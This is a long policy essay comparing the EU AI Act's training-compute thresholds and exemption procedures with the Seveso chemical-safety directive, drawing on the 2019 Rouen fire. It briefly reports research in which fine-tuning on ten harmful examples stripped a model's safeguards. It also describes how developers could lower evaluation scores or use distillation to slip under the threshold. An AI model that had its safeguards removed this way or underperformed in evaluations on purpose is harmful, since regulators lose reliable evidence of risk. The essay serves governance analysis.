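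A single modification can leave a similar gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another firm uses another 2 × 10^24 to modify it. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the criterion, and the original model is still below the threshold. Apparently nobody would have to notify the Commission. This could happen with any model whose original training used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

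### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposes applying the strictest rules to developers based on their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research and development. The rules would cover a company's general conduct, including how it manages risks from models it hasn't released.

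Counting a company's spending would deal with several of the omissions above, because that spending includes separate models, failed experiments and the computation used to generate training data. It would also have handled GPT-5 better than a compute threshold, since OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising even though the final training run was probably smaller. And a start-up that trained one model slightly over a compute threshold would not need the compliance department of a large company.

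There are good objections to applying the rules to companies that spend, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer with better methods could build a dangerous model on a tenth of that budget and not be covered. Salaries would count towards the total, so a company could come under the rules by hiring expensive researchers. A car maker might spend the same amount on self-driving software, which has little to do with the risks in question, so the law would need to define the kind of AI research it covered. Companies could also move spending into subsidiaries or partnerships. SB 53 guards against a similar move in its revenue test by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own.

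The proposal also does little about modifiers. The legal software company would be far too small to qualify, whatever it did to Llama.

A company's budget is an even less direct proxy for hazard than training compute. It is a reasonable basis for duties that concern the whole company, such as security, protection for whistleblowers and a published safety policy, but a regulator can't use it to decide which of the company's models to test. Similarly, Seveso duties apply to the whole site, but the operator must still identify in its safety report which substances and processes could cause a major accident. Lawmakers could use one criterion for companies, to assign general duties, and another for models, to decide which to evaluate.

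### Small additions

Adding tonnes makes physical sense because a second tonne of chlorine can poison roughly as many people as the first, and the order in which they arrived doesn't matter. Under the scaling law for language models, extra compute brings much smaller returns. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an example, a third more compute would reduce the avoidable part of a model's loss by only about 1.4%. A modifier that only did more of the training Meta had already done might therefore change the model very little, even if it passed the threshold.

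Modifiers rarely do that. They use a small amount of computation to change how the model behaves, and the effect depends mostly on what they train it on. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B, is one example. After supervised fine-tuning, the institute trained it on pairs of answers, one rated better than the other, so that it became more likely to give the better kind. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used 150 million tokens. It needed six operations per parameter for training and two more to run a fixed copy of the model for comparison:

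8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/25,000 of the one-third limit. The fine-tuning raised the model's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal but warn that similar techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that may matter for systemic risk.

Removing safeguards can take even less compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The legal software company could therefore make its copy of Llama easier to misuse without meaning to. Fine-tuning a model of Llama's size on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated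 ten times, would take about 2.4 × 10^17 operations, roughly a fifty-millionth of the limit.

Chemicals can behave like this too. If the court-appointed experts were right about the Toulouse explosion, a few dozen kilograms of a swimming-pool chemical set off the ammonium nitrate in a shed that held several hundred tonnes. But the Seveso Directive sets a much lower threshold for ammonium nitrate that no longer meets its specification, whereas the AI Act has no lower threshold for a copy of a model that has lost its safeguards.

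The Commission's argument for the one-third rule offers a partial answer. The Commission says that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit would change the model's systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. If anyone can download the model, Meta would then have to consider in its own risk assessment how easily someone could fine-tune the safeguards away. Requiring this of Meta is more practical than making every small firm assess systemic risk, and Meta is better placed to run the tests, though it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

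Regulators could also judge a modification by its effects. The Joint Research Centre's series of studies, which includes Erben and colleagues' work, has a separate framework for deciding whether a modified model is new based on changes in its behaviour. A modifier could run the same few hundred questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, including requests it should refuse. At 1,000 tokens each, 500 answers from Llama would take about 4 × 10^17 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a typical round of fine-tuning. A short test would miss some changes, and a dishonest modifier could leave out the worst results, but it would catch accidental damage that can't be detected by counting operations.

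## The 2019 Rouen fire and models trained just under the line

In the early hours of 26 September 2019, a fire in the French city of Rouen burned about 9,500 tonnes of products at two adjoining sites. One was a Lubrizol factory that makes engine oil additives and was in Seveso's upper tier. The other was a Normandie Logistique warehouse that was not covered by the Seveso rules. About half the goods in the warehouse belonged to Lubrizol.

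A site can be below a threshold because its business is small, because its operator has made it safer, or because the dangerous stock is now stored elsewhere. An AI model trained with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations can be below its threshold for similar reasons.

### Two sites, one fire

The Rouen fire killed nobody, but its smoke plume was 22 km long and nine people spent a short time in hospital, according to *Incendie sur deux sites industriels aux zones d’entreposage mitoyennes* (2020), a report by BARPI, the French environment ministry's accident bureau. Farmers had to throw away 10 million litres of milk. The table combines BARPI's figures with those from an official inquiry, *L’incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (Chevet, Homobono and colleagues, 2020).

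| | Lubrizol | Normandie Logistique |
|---|---|---|
| What burned | About 5,250 t | About 4,250 t, of which 1,690 t belonged to Lubrizol and most of the rest was food gum |
| Status | Seveso upper tier | Outside Seveso |
| Hazard study | Yes | Never required |
| Sprinklers | In the largest storage building | None |
| Water reserve for fires | 2,000 m³ | None |
| Staff on site that night | Yes | No |

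Lubrizol's factory was in the upper tier mainly because of substances that are toxic to aquatic life. BARPI counts 584 tonnes of these in the fire, against an upper-tier limit of 200 tonnes. Some had a milder classification, for which the limit is normally 500 tonnes, but the total is above that too. Chevet and colleagues attribute the site's upper-tier status to the summation rule, while BARPI writes that the site exceeded several limits directly.

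Those 584 tonnes were only about 6% of what burned. Most of Lubrizol's products were liquids with a flash point (the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite) above 93°C. The Seveso rules classify a liquid as flammable only if its flash point is 60°C or less, so thousands of tonnes of fuel for the fire added nothing to the site's physical-hazard sum. Chevet and colleagues point out that such liquids are hard to ignite but can burn as fast as flammable ones once a fire has heated them. The factory was in Seveso's strictest tier, though largely because of a different hazard from the one that caused the disaster.

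The heat melted 1,000-litre plastic containers in Lubrizol's yard, and the liquid inside spread as a burning pool. Sprinklers protected the largest storage building for over an hour, until the factory's water ran out. Firefighters eventually used more than 20,000 m³ of water, ten times Lubrizol's reserve.

Witnesses and alarm records place the start of the fire in an area that covers part of both sites. French prosecutors charged Lubrizol in 2020 with pollution and failure to meet safety standards, and the company said it would defend itself, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Lubrizol Vows to Fight Charges*. Normandie Logistique immediately denied any part in the fire, according to the campaign group Notre Affaire à Tous in *L’entreprise Lubrizol mise en examen pour déversement de substances nuisibles* (2020). There appears to be no published judgment on where the fire began.

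### How the warehouse stayed outside

Under Seveso, the total for an operator's site includes all the stock there, whoever owns it. Lubrizol's goods in the warehouse therefore counted towards Normandie Logistique's total, not Lubrizol's. BARPI doesn't divide the 584 tonnes of aquatic toxins between the two sites, so it isn't possible to tell from its figures how close the warehouse was to a Seveso limit.

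Below the Seveso thresholds, France has its own three regimes, from lightest to strictest: declaration, registration and authorisation. A covered warehouse for combustible goods falls under declaration from 5,000 cubic metres, registration from 50,000 and authorisation from 300,000. Normandie Logistique's warehouse had a storage volume of about 82,000 cubic metres, so it fell under registration. Volume is an even cruder proxy for hazard than tonnage. Chevet and colleagues criticise the system for treating warehouses of the same size alike, whether they hold a little combustible material or thousands of tonnes. The system also left out open-air stocks of liquids with a flash point above 93°C, which included most of the liquids in Lubrizol's yard.

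The warehouse's official status was also out of date. Its first enclosed buildings dated from the early 1950s. Changes in the law moved it into the authorisation regime in 1992 and into the lighter registration regime in 2010. Both times, it kept the rights of an existing site without making the required declaration. The authorities still listed it under the lightest regime and supervised it accordingly.

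The AI Act gives older models a similar transitional right, but only until August 2027. The French exemption had no end date for many requirements. Chevet and colleagues recommended requiring old sites to produce an expert report showing they could continue operating safely, and suggested a review every ten years.

Inspectors had visited Lubrizol more than 30 times between 2013 and 2019. At a hearing of the French National Assembly, one speaker said that checks on sites outside Seveso seemed to have been few and called Normandie Logistique a glaring example. *Lubrizol : le sénat tonne contre la «cacophonie gouvernementale»* (Paris-Normandie, 2020) reports that a Senate inquiry also criticised blind spots in prevention. Beyond Rouen, *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l’environnement*, by the state audit office (Cour des comptes), finds that weak checks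 on sites under the declaration regime add to long-term risks.

### The duty to consider neighbours

Article 9 of the Seveso Directive covers domino effects, in which an accident at one site causes or worsens an accident at another. The authorities must identify Seveso sites where this could happen because of their location and what they store. The operators of those sites must then exchange information so that each can account for the others' hazards in its prevention policy, safety report and emergency plan. They must also cooperate in informing neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover.

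These neighbours have no matching duty to reply. A Seveso operator must include any details it has about nearby sites in its notification to the authority, even if those sites fall outside the directive. Normandie Logistique didn't have to study how a fire in its warehouse might reach Lubrizol.

Lubrizol did have to consider the warehouse. Chevet and colleagues explain that a Seveso site's hazard study must cover domino effects both to and from its neighbours, including effects from neighbours not subject to the Seveso rules. Lubrizol's study covered neither direction. Whichever site the fire started on, it must have spread to the other.

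The study also underestimated the chance of a fire in the open. It put the yearly chance of a major fire at one outdoor store at 2.3 in 10,000, but Chevet and colleagues thought it was above 1 in 1,000, more than four times as high. They suggested cheap precautions such as a surveillance camera. The rule on neighbours was therefore broad enough to cover this danger, at least on Lubrizol's side of the wall, but neither the company nor the inspectors had applied it properly.

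France has since changed its rules for smaller sites. *Réglementation post-Lubrizol/NL Logistique*, a page from the regional environmental authority, DREAL Normandie, describes new requirements for flammable-liquid stores under the registration and declaration regimes. Chevet and colleagues had also proposed creating a class for warehouses with large stocks of combustible liquids, and inspecting Seveso sites together with their neighbours. Lubrizol's factory was still in the upper tier in January 2026, according to a state inspection report (Géorisques, 2026).

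Another warehouse near Rouen, belonging to Bolloré Logistics, burned down in January 2023. It held 12,300 vehicle batteries without authorisation, according to AFP's *La pollution des eaux sous un entrepôt Bolloré incendié en 2023*. The batteries belonged to Blue Solutions, another company in the same group. As in 2019, a manufacturer's goods were stored in a logistics warehouse that was subject to the wrong level of control.

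### Why a site is below the threshold

Many sites are below a Seveso threshold because their business requires little dangerous material. The operator of a warehouse that stores only food gum, for example, hasn't avoided any duties, and stricter ones would mostly produce paperwork.

Other operators reduce the hazard itself. Lubrizol agreed to remove two tanks of liquefied petroleum gas as part of a local risk-prevention plan approved in 2014. According to BARPI, the tanks had stood between the factory and the warehouse, close to where the fire later broke out. Removing them didn't take the factory out of the upper tier, but it may have prevented a much worse accident. At a smaller site, the same decision could rightly have ended the operator's Seveso duties.

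An operator can also move or divide stock without reducing the total. Lubrizol kept goods in the warehouse next door, where they did not count towards its own total, although there is no evidence that the company was trying to avoid Seveso. It was already in the upper tier, and the two firms did business because they were neighbours. They had discussed selling all or part of the warehouse site to Lubrizol. If the sale had gone through, the same drums in the same building would have counted towards Lubrizol's total, and its hazard study would have had to cover them.

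The European Commission's totals count only the sites in each tier, so they don't show how often each reason keeps a site outside. Counts of sites leaving a program can mislead too. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, like Seveso, applies above set quantities. A waterworks could leave it by replacing chlorine gas with bleach, which removes the danger of a chlorine cloud from a burst tank, or by keeping less chlorine and ordering it more often. Either change would count as one departure, though they aren't equally safe.

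Suppose a plant uses 60 tonnes of chlorine a year. If it takes five deliveries of 12 tonnes, it exceeds Seveso's lower-tier limit of 10 tonnes. If it takes ten deliveries of 6 tonnes, each arriving as the last runs out, it stays outside Seveso. The smaller deliveries halve the worst leak at the plant but double the number of hose connections and lorry journeys. The risk from connecting hoses probably rises. Seveso doesn't cover the journeys, but if each is equally likely to end in an accident, the average amount spilled on the road each year stays the same, because there are twice as many accidents with half as much chlorine in each.

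So smaller stocks partly reduce risk and partly move it elsewhere. Transport appears to be the smaller problem overall in French records collected by Chevet and colleagues. Transport of dangerous goods accounted for 9% of recorded technological accidents in 2015 and 4% in 2018, while regulated industrial sites accounted for about 70% in both years. However, these figures aren't adjusted for the tonnes involved, and lorries may pass schools that are far from any factory.

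### Why a model is below the threshold

Most AI models are also below 10^25 FLOP for ordinary reasons. A university group with a budget of $100,000 couldn't pay for a training run that large, and a company that wants a model to sort invoices doesn't need one. Efficient training can keep the total low too, as with DeepSeek-R1, so a low total isn't evidence that the developer was avoiding the European rules.

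Real reductions in hazard are harder to recognise in AI than in chemical storage. A chemical operator who removes half a tank of chlorine lowers both the hazard and the quantity counted toward the threshold. An AI developer who wants a safer model usually removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests. Neither step lowers the training compute, and the refusal training slightly raises it. A developer can lower the compute by training for less time, but that weakens the model's useful abilities along with its dangerous ones.

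Moving the hazard elsewhere is easier, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, or its users can spend more computation on each answer. Splitting training across several facilities doesn't lower the legal total, because the AI Act counts all the computation that goes into a model, but it can make the total harder to check.

### Looking for a cluster

If developers were deliberately staying under a threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above. No published analysis appears to show such a cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, is fairly close to the European threshold, but it came out in September 2024, almost a year before the duties for general-purpose models began.

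The lack of evidence doesn't rule out avoidance, because a cluster of models just under the threshold would be hard to see. Many companies publish no figures for training compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. If 20 developers had all aimed for 9 × 10^24, a chart of outside estimates might show their models scattered on both sides of the threshold.

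The Commission could run a better test by using providers' own compute figures to compare the number of models between, say, 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 with the number between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25. The two ranges are about equally wide proportionally, so the numbers should be roughly similar if developers weren't avoiding the threshold. But the Act doesn't require developers below the threshold to notify the Commission, so models in the lower range would be harder to count. Seveso authorities have the same difficulty with sites just below a limit.

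The companies that build the most advanced models probably have little reason to stay below 10^25, because they compete on capability and several already train with many times that amount. A medium-sized firm planning a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 has the strongest incentive to stay below the line. Cutting the run to 9 × 10^24 would spare the firm the systemic-risk duties and reduce the model's performance very little. With the example scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the avoidable part of the model's loss would rise by about 1.4%.

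The American threshold has had less time to affect anyone because California's law took effect only in January 2026. Few firms could afford a training run of nearly 10^26 operations.

### What a smaller run gives up

Heim and Koessler's main response to the concern about avoidance is that a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, gets a less capable model. This argument is reasonable when the cut in compute is large. If a developer planned a run of 10^26 operations and stopped at 9 × 10^24, the avoidable loss would be about 13% higher on the same assumption. That could make the model considerably worse at long tasks, where small differences in loss can have large effects.

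The argument is much weaker when a larger model is available to learn from. In the earlier example, generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B and training a model with 8 billion parameters on them took about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, a developer could use more than 11 trillion tokens, about three quarters as many as Meta used to train Llama, before reaching 10^25 operations. The European threshold would therefore hardly restrict distillation into a small model.

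Distillation usually can't transfer all of a teacher model's knowledge to a small model. Someone also has to train the teacher, and that developer will often already have the systemic-risk duties. But if anyone can download the teacher, its developer may have no way of knowing who is distilling it.

Extra computation after training can also make up for a smaller run. Research cited by Heim and Koessler suggests that later improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the original compute, which would more than offset what a developer gave up by staying just below the threshold. Some of these improvements require more computation for every answer, much as a chemical plant that stores less needs more frequent deliveries.

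Because those extra operations add to the cost of every answer, a company with millions of customers may prefer to train a larger model once and spend less on each one. Someone who wants to break into a single valuable computer system can pay for a lot of computation to get one answer. Training with less compute may therefore make a product worse for ordinary customers without doing much to stop a determined attacker.

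### Many small depots and many small models

A hundred depots with 9 tonnes of chlorine each would hold 900 tonnes in total, but none would reach Seveso's limit of 10 tonnes. If they are far apart, a leak at one doesn't make a leak at another more likely, and each can harm only the people nearby, so the danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of depots. It grows faster when they are side by side, as the two sites at Rouen were.

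A large group of models could matter more than a large group of depots, because an attacker can choose among all the models from anywhere. Suppose each of a hundred models has an independent 2% chance of combining a dangerous ability with weak safeguards. The chance that at least one does is about 87%, and an attacker needs only one. If each of a hundred depots had a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, there would be two leaks a year on average, but nobody could choose where they happened.

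But models aren't really independent, because many learn from the same data or from the same larger model. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one is dangerous, but if one is, dozens of others may well be too. In that case, a regulator would achieve very little by withdrawing only the first.

Additional models add less danger than additional depots, because each new depot puts more people at risk, while a new model with the same ability as an existing one gives an attacker almost nothing extra. Many models below the threshold are also weaker than older ones that people can already download, and software companies can use models below the threshold to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. The number of models below 10^25 is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends far more on the most capable of them, especially if their safeguards are weak.

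The AI Act's systemic-risk duties include no equivalent of Seveso's Article 9. Providers of the largest models must assess the risks of their own models, but they don't have to exchange information with the developers of smaller models distilled from them. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to know which models to examine. It could sensibly start with smaller models distilled from very capable ones, for much the same reason that French inspectors should now check warehouses next to Seveso sites.

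## Disputing the number: exemption for a model and for a substance

Under the AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the strict class. The provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold into that class. The operator of a chemical site can dispute how many tonnes it holds or which category a substance belongs to, but once the sum reaches 1, Seveso applies however safe the site is.

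### An older model at 2 × 10^25

Suppose a European company released a language model in spring 2025, after training it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2026 its competitors sell much better models, and the company thinks its own is no longer among the most advanced. It can't get below the threshold of 10^25 by disputing the count, because the Commission allows an error of 30%, and even a total 30% lower would be 1.4 × 10^25.

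The procedure starts with a notification. Under Article 52, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a provider has two weeks to submit it after its model passes the threshold or after learning that the model will. The European Commission expects the notification to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. This company has until August 2027, the Commission's deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025.

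A company submits any argument for an exemption with its notification. It can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities because it no longer matches the most advanced models, or it can concede that the model has them and argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission gives no example of a reason it would accept, though a very small number of users might be one, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason because, in its view, a well-protected model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

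The argument about capabilities works better for a company with an older model, because the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time and doesn't tie it to any fixed ability. A model can therefore stop counting as having high-impact capabilities because other companies have released better models, even though it hasn't changed and still has any dangerous ability it had before.

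The company has to supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's design, its training data and techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle. The Act allows the Commission to specify official tests and benchmarks in delegated acts, but the Commission had not done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025.

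The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case for a model at twice the threshold than for one at fifty times. The guidelines don't specify how far behind the most advanced models a model has to be. Erben and colleagues suggested using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the Commission hasn't adopted a number.

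Before refusing, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or refuses. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime, so if a new model's provider waits eight months for an answer, it has to meet them throughout. An acceptance ends the duties only from the day the provider hears of it. The company with the older model is in a better position, since its duties don't start until August 2027 and it could presumably notify early enough to have an answer by then. But its model looks more dated every month, which is a reason to wait.

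### After the decision

A provider must notify the Commission again, and may lose its exemption, if the facts behind the exemption change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. For example, if the company gave its old model the kind of reasoning training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, the benchmark results in its file would no longer describe the model, and it would have to submit a new notification. The Commission can also designate an exempted model later, for instance because the model has become very widely used.

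A refusal seems harder to reopen. Article 52(5) lets a provider request a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model using the Annex XIII criteria (described below), and again six months after each unsuccessful request. But a provider whose model was classified because of its compute has no equivalent right, although such models become outdated just as quickly.

A model that was among the best in the world when its provider notified the Commission of it in 2026 might be far behind three years later. The provider could argue that the model left the class automatically when it stopped matching the best, since the definition is relative, but the Commission's guidelines describe no such exit. The provider could write to the Commission anyway, or hope that the Commission will raise the threshold for everyone. A provider whose model the Commission picked out individually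 has a clearer right, and it's hard to think of a good reason for the difference.

The provider can request reassessment only if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If it thinks the Commission made a mistake at the outset, it would presumably have to go to the EU's courts.

### A model below the line

Now suppose another company trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It is very good at using software, and 20,000 European businesses have connected it to their internal systems. Its compute is 40% below the threshold, so its provider has not notified anyone.

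Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate this model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, whose independent experts advise on enforcement. The panel can send an alert when it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

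Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider. As adopted in 2024, it has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences given as an example
- capabilities, including benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
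- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists users, scalability and access to tools as example criteria, and the hypothetical model would rate highly on all three. Its 20,000 business users are twice the number needed for the presumption about reach. Reach is one of seven criteria, so this isn't decisive, but it gives the Commission a reason to examine the model. The reach criterion also lets the Commission consider how widely people use a model, which the 10^25 threshold doesn't measure.

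The duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider of its decision. If a company passes the threshold and doesn't notify, the Commission can designate its model too, but the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the company may have to pay a fine.

To help it find such models, the Commission has set up a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider. These may not help with a model that has only a few customers, who may not want to complain.

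### Decisions so far

By early December 2026, neither the official list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires nor any decision designating a model or ruling on a provider's request for exemption seemed to have been published. Providers may well have sent notifications and arguments in confidence, but there seems to be no public precedent for how far behind the most advanced models a model must be to qualify for exemption.

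The publicly known enforcement consists of questions to companies. The first were the August requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to the 24th, not the 29th. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Both requests concern how companies are meeting their duties, and neither seems to be about which models belong in the class.

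### Removing a substance from Seveso

Seveso also allows exemptions, but only for a substance as a whole, so an operator can't obtain one for a single site. Under Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the Commission must assess whether a substance can in practice cause a major accident when a member state claims that it can't and submits supporting evidence. The Commission can also begin an assessment itself. An operator who thinks a substance qualifies therefore has to persuade a government or the Commission to take up the case.

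The test is whether the substance could release matter or energy that might cause a major accident, under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. The assessment must be based on at least one of three characteristics: the substance's physical form, inherent properties, or maximum concentration in a mixture. The most important inherent properties are those that affect how the substance would spread, such as vapour pressure, which indicates how readily it evaporates.

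For example, a government might claim an exemption for a poisonous solid that manufacturers sell only as large, hard pellets. The solid doesn't evaporate and produces hardly any dust, so a spill would stay on the warehouse floor, where someone could sweep it up. These properties support the claim, but it would fail if burning pellets gave off toxic smoke, because a warehouse fire is a foreseeable abnormal condition. The government would have to list all the properties relevant to health, fire and the environment, and describe the conditions in which companies store and use the substance.

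Packaging can also count, particularly where EU law already regulates it. The directive refers to "generic packing", the kind that normally goes with the substance. One operator's unusually good drums wouldn't help, because the exclusion would also apply to an operator whose drums leak. The AI rules are similar in this respect, since the Commission refuses to consider an AI provider's safeguards.

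After a successful assessment, the Commission still has to propose legislation, and the Parliament and the Council have to pass it. If they do, the substance stops counting at every site in the Union. An AI provider needs only one Commission decision, which affects one model.

The two exemptions also differ in that Article 4 concerns what a substance can do, whereas the usual argument under Article 52 is about how a model compares with its competitors. Chlorine would never be excluded on the grounds that phosgene is worse. An AI provider can win an exemption with roughly that argument, so dozens of models with a dangerous ability could leave the class together once better ones appear.

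### Relief for one site

After classifying a site, a Seveso authority can still take account of the site's individual circumstances. Under Article 12(8), it may decide that an upper-tier site doesn't need an external emergency plan, which public authorities write for the surrounding area. It must base this decision on the operator's safety report and give its reasons. If the site is close to another member state, the authorities there must also be told.

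Suppose a warehouse holds 250 tonnes of substances that are very toxic to aquatic life, which is 50 tonnes over the upper-tier limit. It stands over a sealed basin large enough to hold the whole stock and the water needed to fight a fire. The safety report shows that nothing could reach the river, and the authority waives the external emergency plan. The site stays in the upper tier, and its operator must still review the safety report, keep an internal emergency plan and expect regular inspections, so someone will probably notice if the basin cracks.

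The authority could be wrong. At Rouen, an authority that had considered only the river would have failed to account for the smoke from Lubrizol's fire. But the mistake would have removed only one of the operator's duties.

The basin counts in the operator's favour here, whereas a safeguard does not help an AI provider that asks for an exemption. Safeguards can still affect how the provider meets its duties, because the European Commission says that the measures providers take should be proportionate to the systemic risks. Under both laws, precautions affect what the operator or provider must do but not the classification. The difference is that Seveso names a particular duty that an authority can remove.

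| | AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Seveso tonnages |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | The provider can argue for an exemption | The operator can't argue that the site is safe |
| Below the line | The Commission can designate a model | The directive gives no power to designate a site |
| What an exemption covers | One model | One substance, at every site |
| Who decides | The Commission | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
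| Test for exemption | Usually, not among the most advanced models | Unable in practice to cause a major accident |
| Relief from one duty | Proportionate measures | No external emergency plan |

### What an open presumption costs

A chemicals company can work out its tier before it builds a plant, and a competitor's bigger plant won't change the result. An AI developer can work out its compute just as early, but whether it gets an exemption depends on what other companies have released by the time it notifies, on a standard nobody has expressed in numbers, and on a decision that has no deadline. A sensible developer would budget for the full duties rather than count on an exemption.

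A presumption allows mistakes to be corrected, which matters more for AI because compute is the weaker proxy. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would keep every outdated model above it in the strict class and would always exclude a model like DeepSeek-R1. Seveso would have benefited from some of this flexibility at Rouen, where a power to designate sites would have let the French authorities bring the Normandie Logistique warehouse under the directive because of its stock and its neighbour. They might well not have used that power, though, since even their record of the warehouse's national status was out of date.

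The accuracy a presumption adds depends on how well the regulator judges evidence. Suppose it receives 50 requests for exemption, 30 for harmless models and 20 for dangerous ones. If the regulator judges 90% of each group correctly, it exempts 27 harmless models and 2 dangerous ones. At 70%, it exempts 21 harmless models and 6 dangerous ones. A firm rule would exempt none of the 50, so 30 companies would do unnecessary work and no dangerous model would escape the duties. Putting the burden of proof on the provider brings the presumption somewhat closer to the firm rule, because the regulator can refuse any request that leaves it in doubt.

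The older model is about the easiest case for a regulator, because people have used it for over a year and independent researchers have probably tested it alongside newer ones. A model that hasn't been trained yet is much harder to assess, because the file contains only forecasts. Developers normally want high scores, but a developer seeking an exemption wants low ones, and it can get them by giving the model too little time or too few tools. To check the scores, the Commission could compare the file with what the developer tells its customers, or run its own evaluation of the model.

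The Commission has some staff to do this. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, puts the AI Office's staff at more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of these people may also belong to the evaluation unit of 36 reported elsewhere, so adding the figures could count them twice. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) lists outside research that the Commission has published on the two hardest questions, how to identify high-impact capabilities and how to measure a model's reach.

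The workload could still be hard to manage. If providers asked for exemptions for a quarter of the 103 to 306 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast, the office would have roughly 26 to 77 requests to judge. Many might arrive together, because the providers of older models all have the same deadline, and many requests will rely on the same argument.

The Act describes the exemption as exceptional, but if "most advanced" meant the top 20 models, at least 80% of the models above the threshold in that forecast would fall outside the top 20. Most providers in the strict class would then have a reasonable case for exemption. This would mean that the threshold was in the wrong place, and reviewing applications one by one would be a slow way to address that.

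The Commission also has to trust much of what it reads. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. They were writing about enforcement in general, but the point applies especially to exemptions, because a misleading file could free a company from the duties that might have revealed the file was misleading.

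A waiver like Seveso's would suit the older model better than a full exemption. The company could keep reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft, while doing fewer new evaluations of a system that had hardly changed. If the Commission misjudged the model, it would lose only some evaluations, whereas a mistaken exemption under the present procedure removes all the systemic-risk duties.

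## Heavy fuel oil in 2012 and the AI Act's 10^25 line today

An exemption deals with one model or one substance. If a threshold is wrong for most of the cases it covers, someone has to change the number. Changing the classification that the number depends on can have much the same effect on the firms that must comply. Seveso has been through both kinds of change, most clearly with heavy fuel oil, a thick fuel that power stations and cement works burn.

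### From the old classes to CLP

Seveso II took its hazard categories from two older EU directives on labelling chemicals. The CLP Regulation replaced those directives and became compulsory for all substances and mixtures in June 2015, so legislators had to rewrite Annex I by then. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) found that most categories carried over easily to CLP, but those for toxicity did not.

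The old system had two main groups of poisons, "very toxic" and "toxic". CLP spreads them over three categories with different cut-offs, and classifies a substance separately for swallowing, skin contact and inhalation. A substance used to count as very toxic if an oral dose of up to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the test animals. The limit for CLP's Category 1 is 5 milligrams, so a poison with a lethal dose of 10 milligrams moved from "very toxic" to Category 2.

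The Commission compared four ways of mapping the old groups onto the new categories. The table simplifies the version legislators adopted, which EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2012) reproduces.

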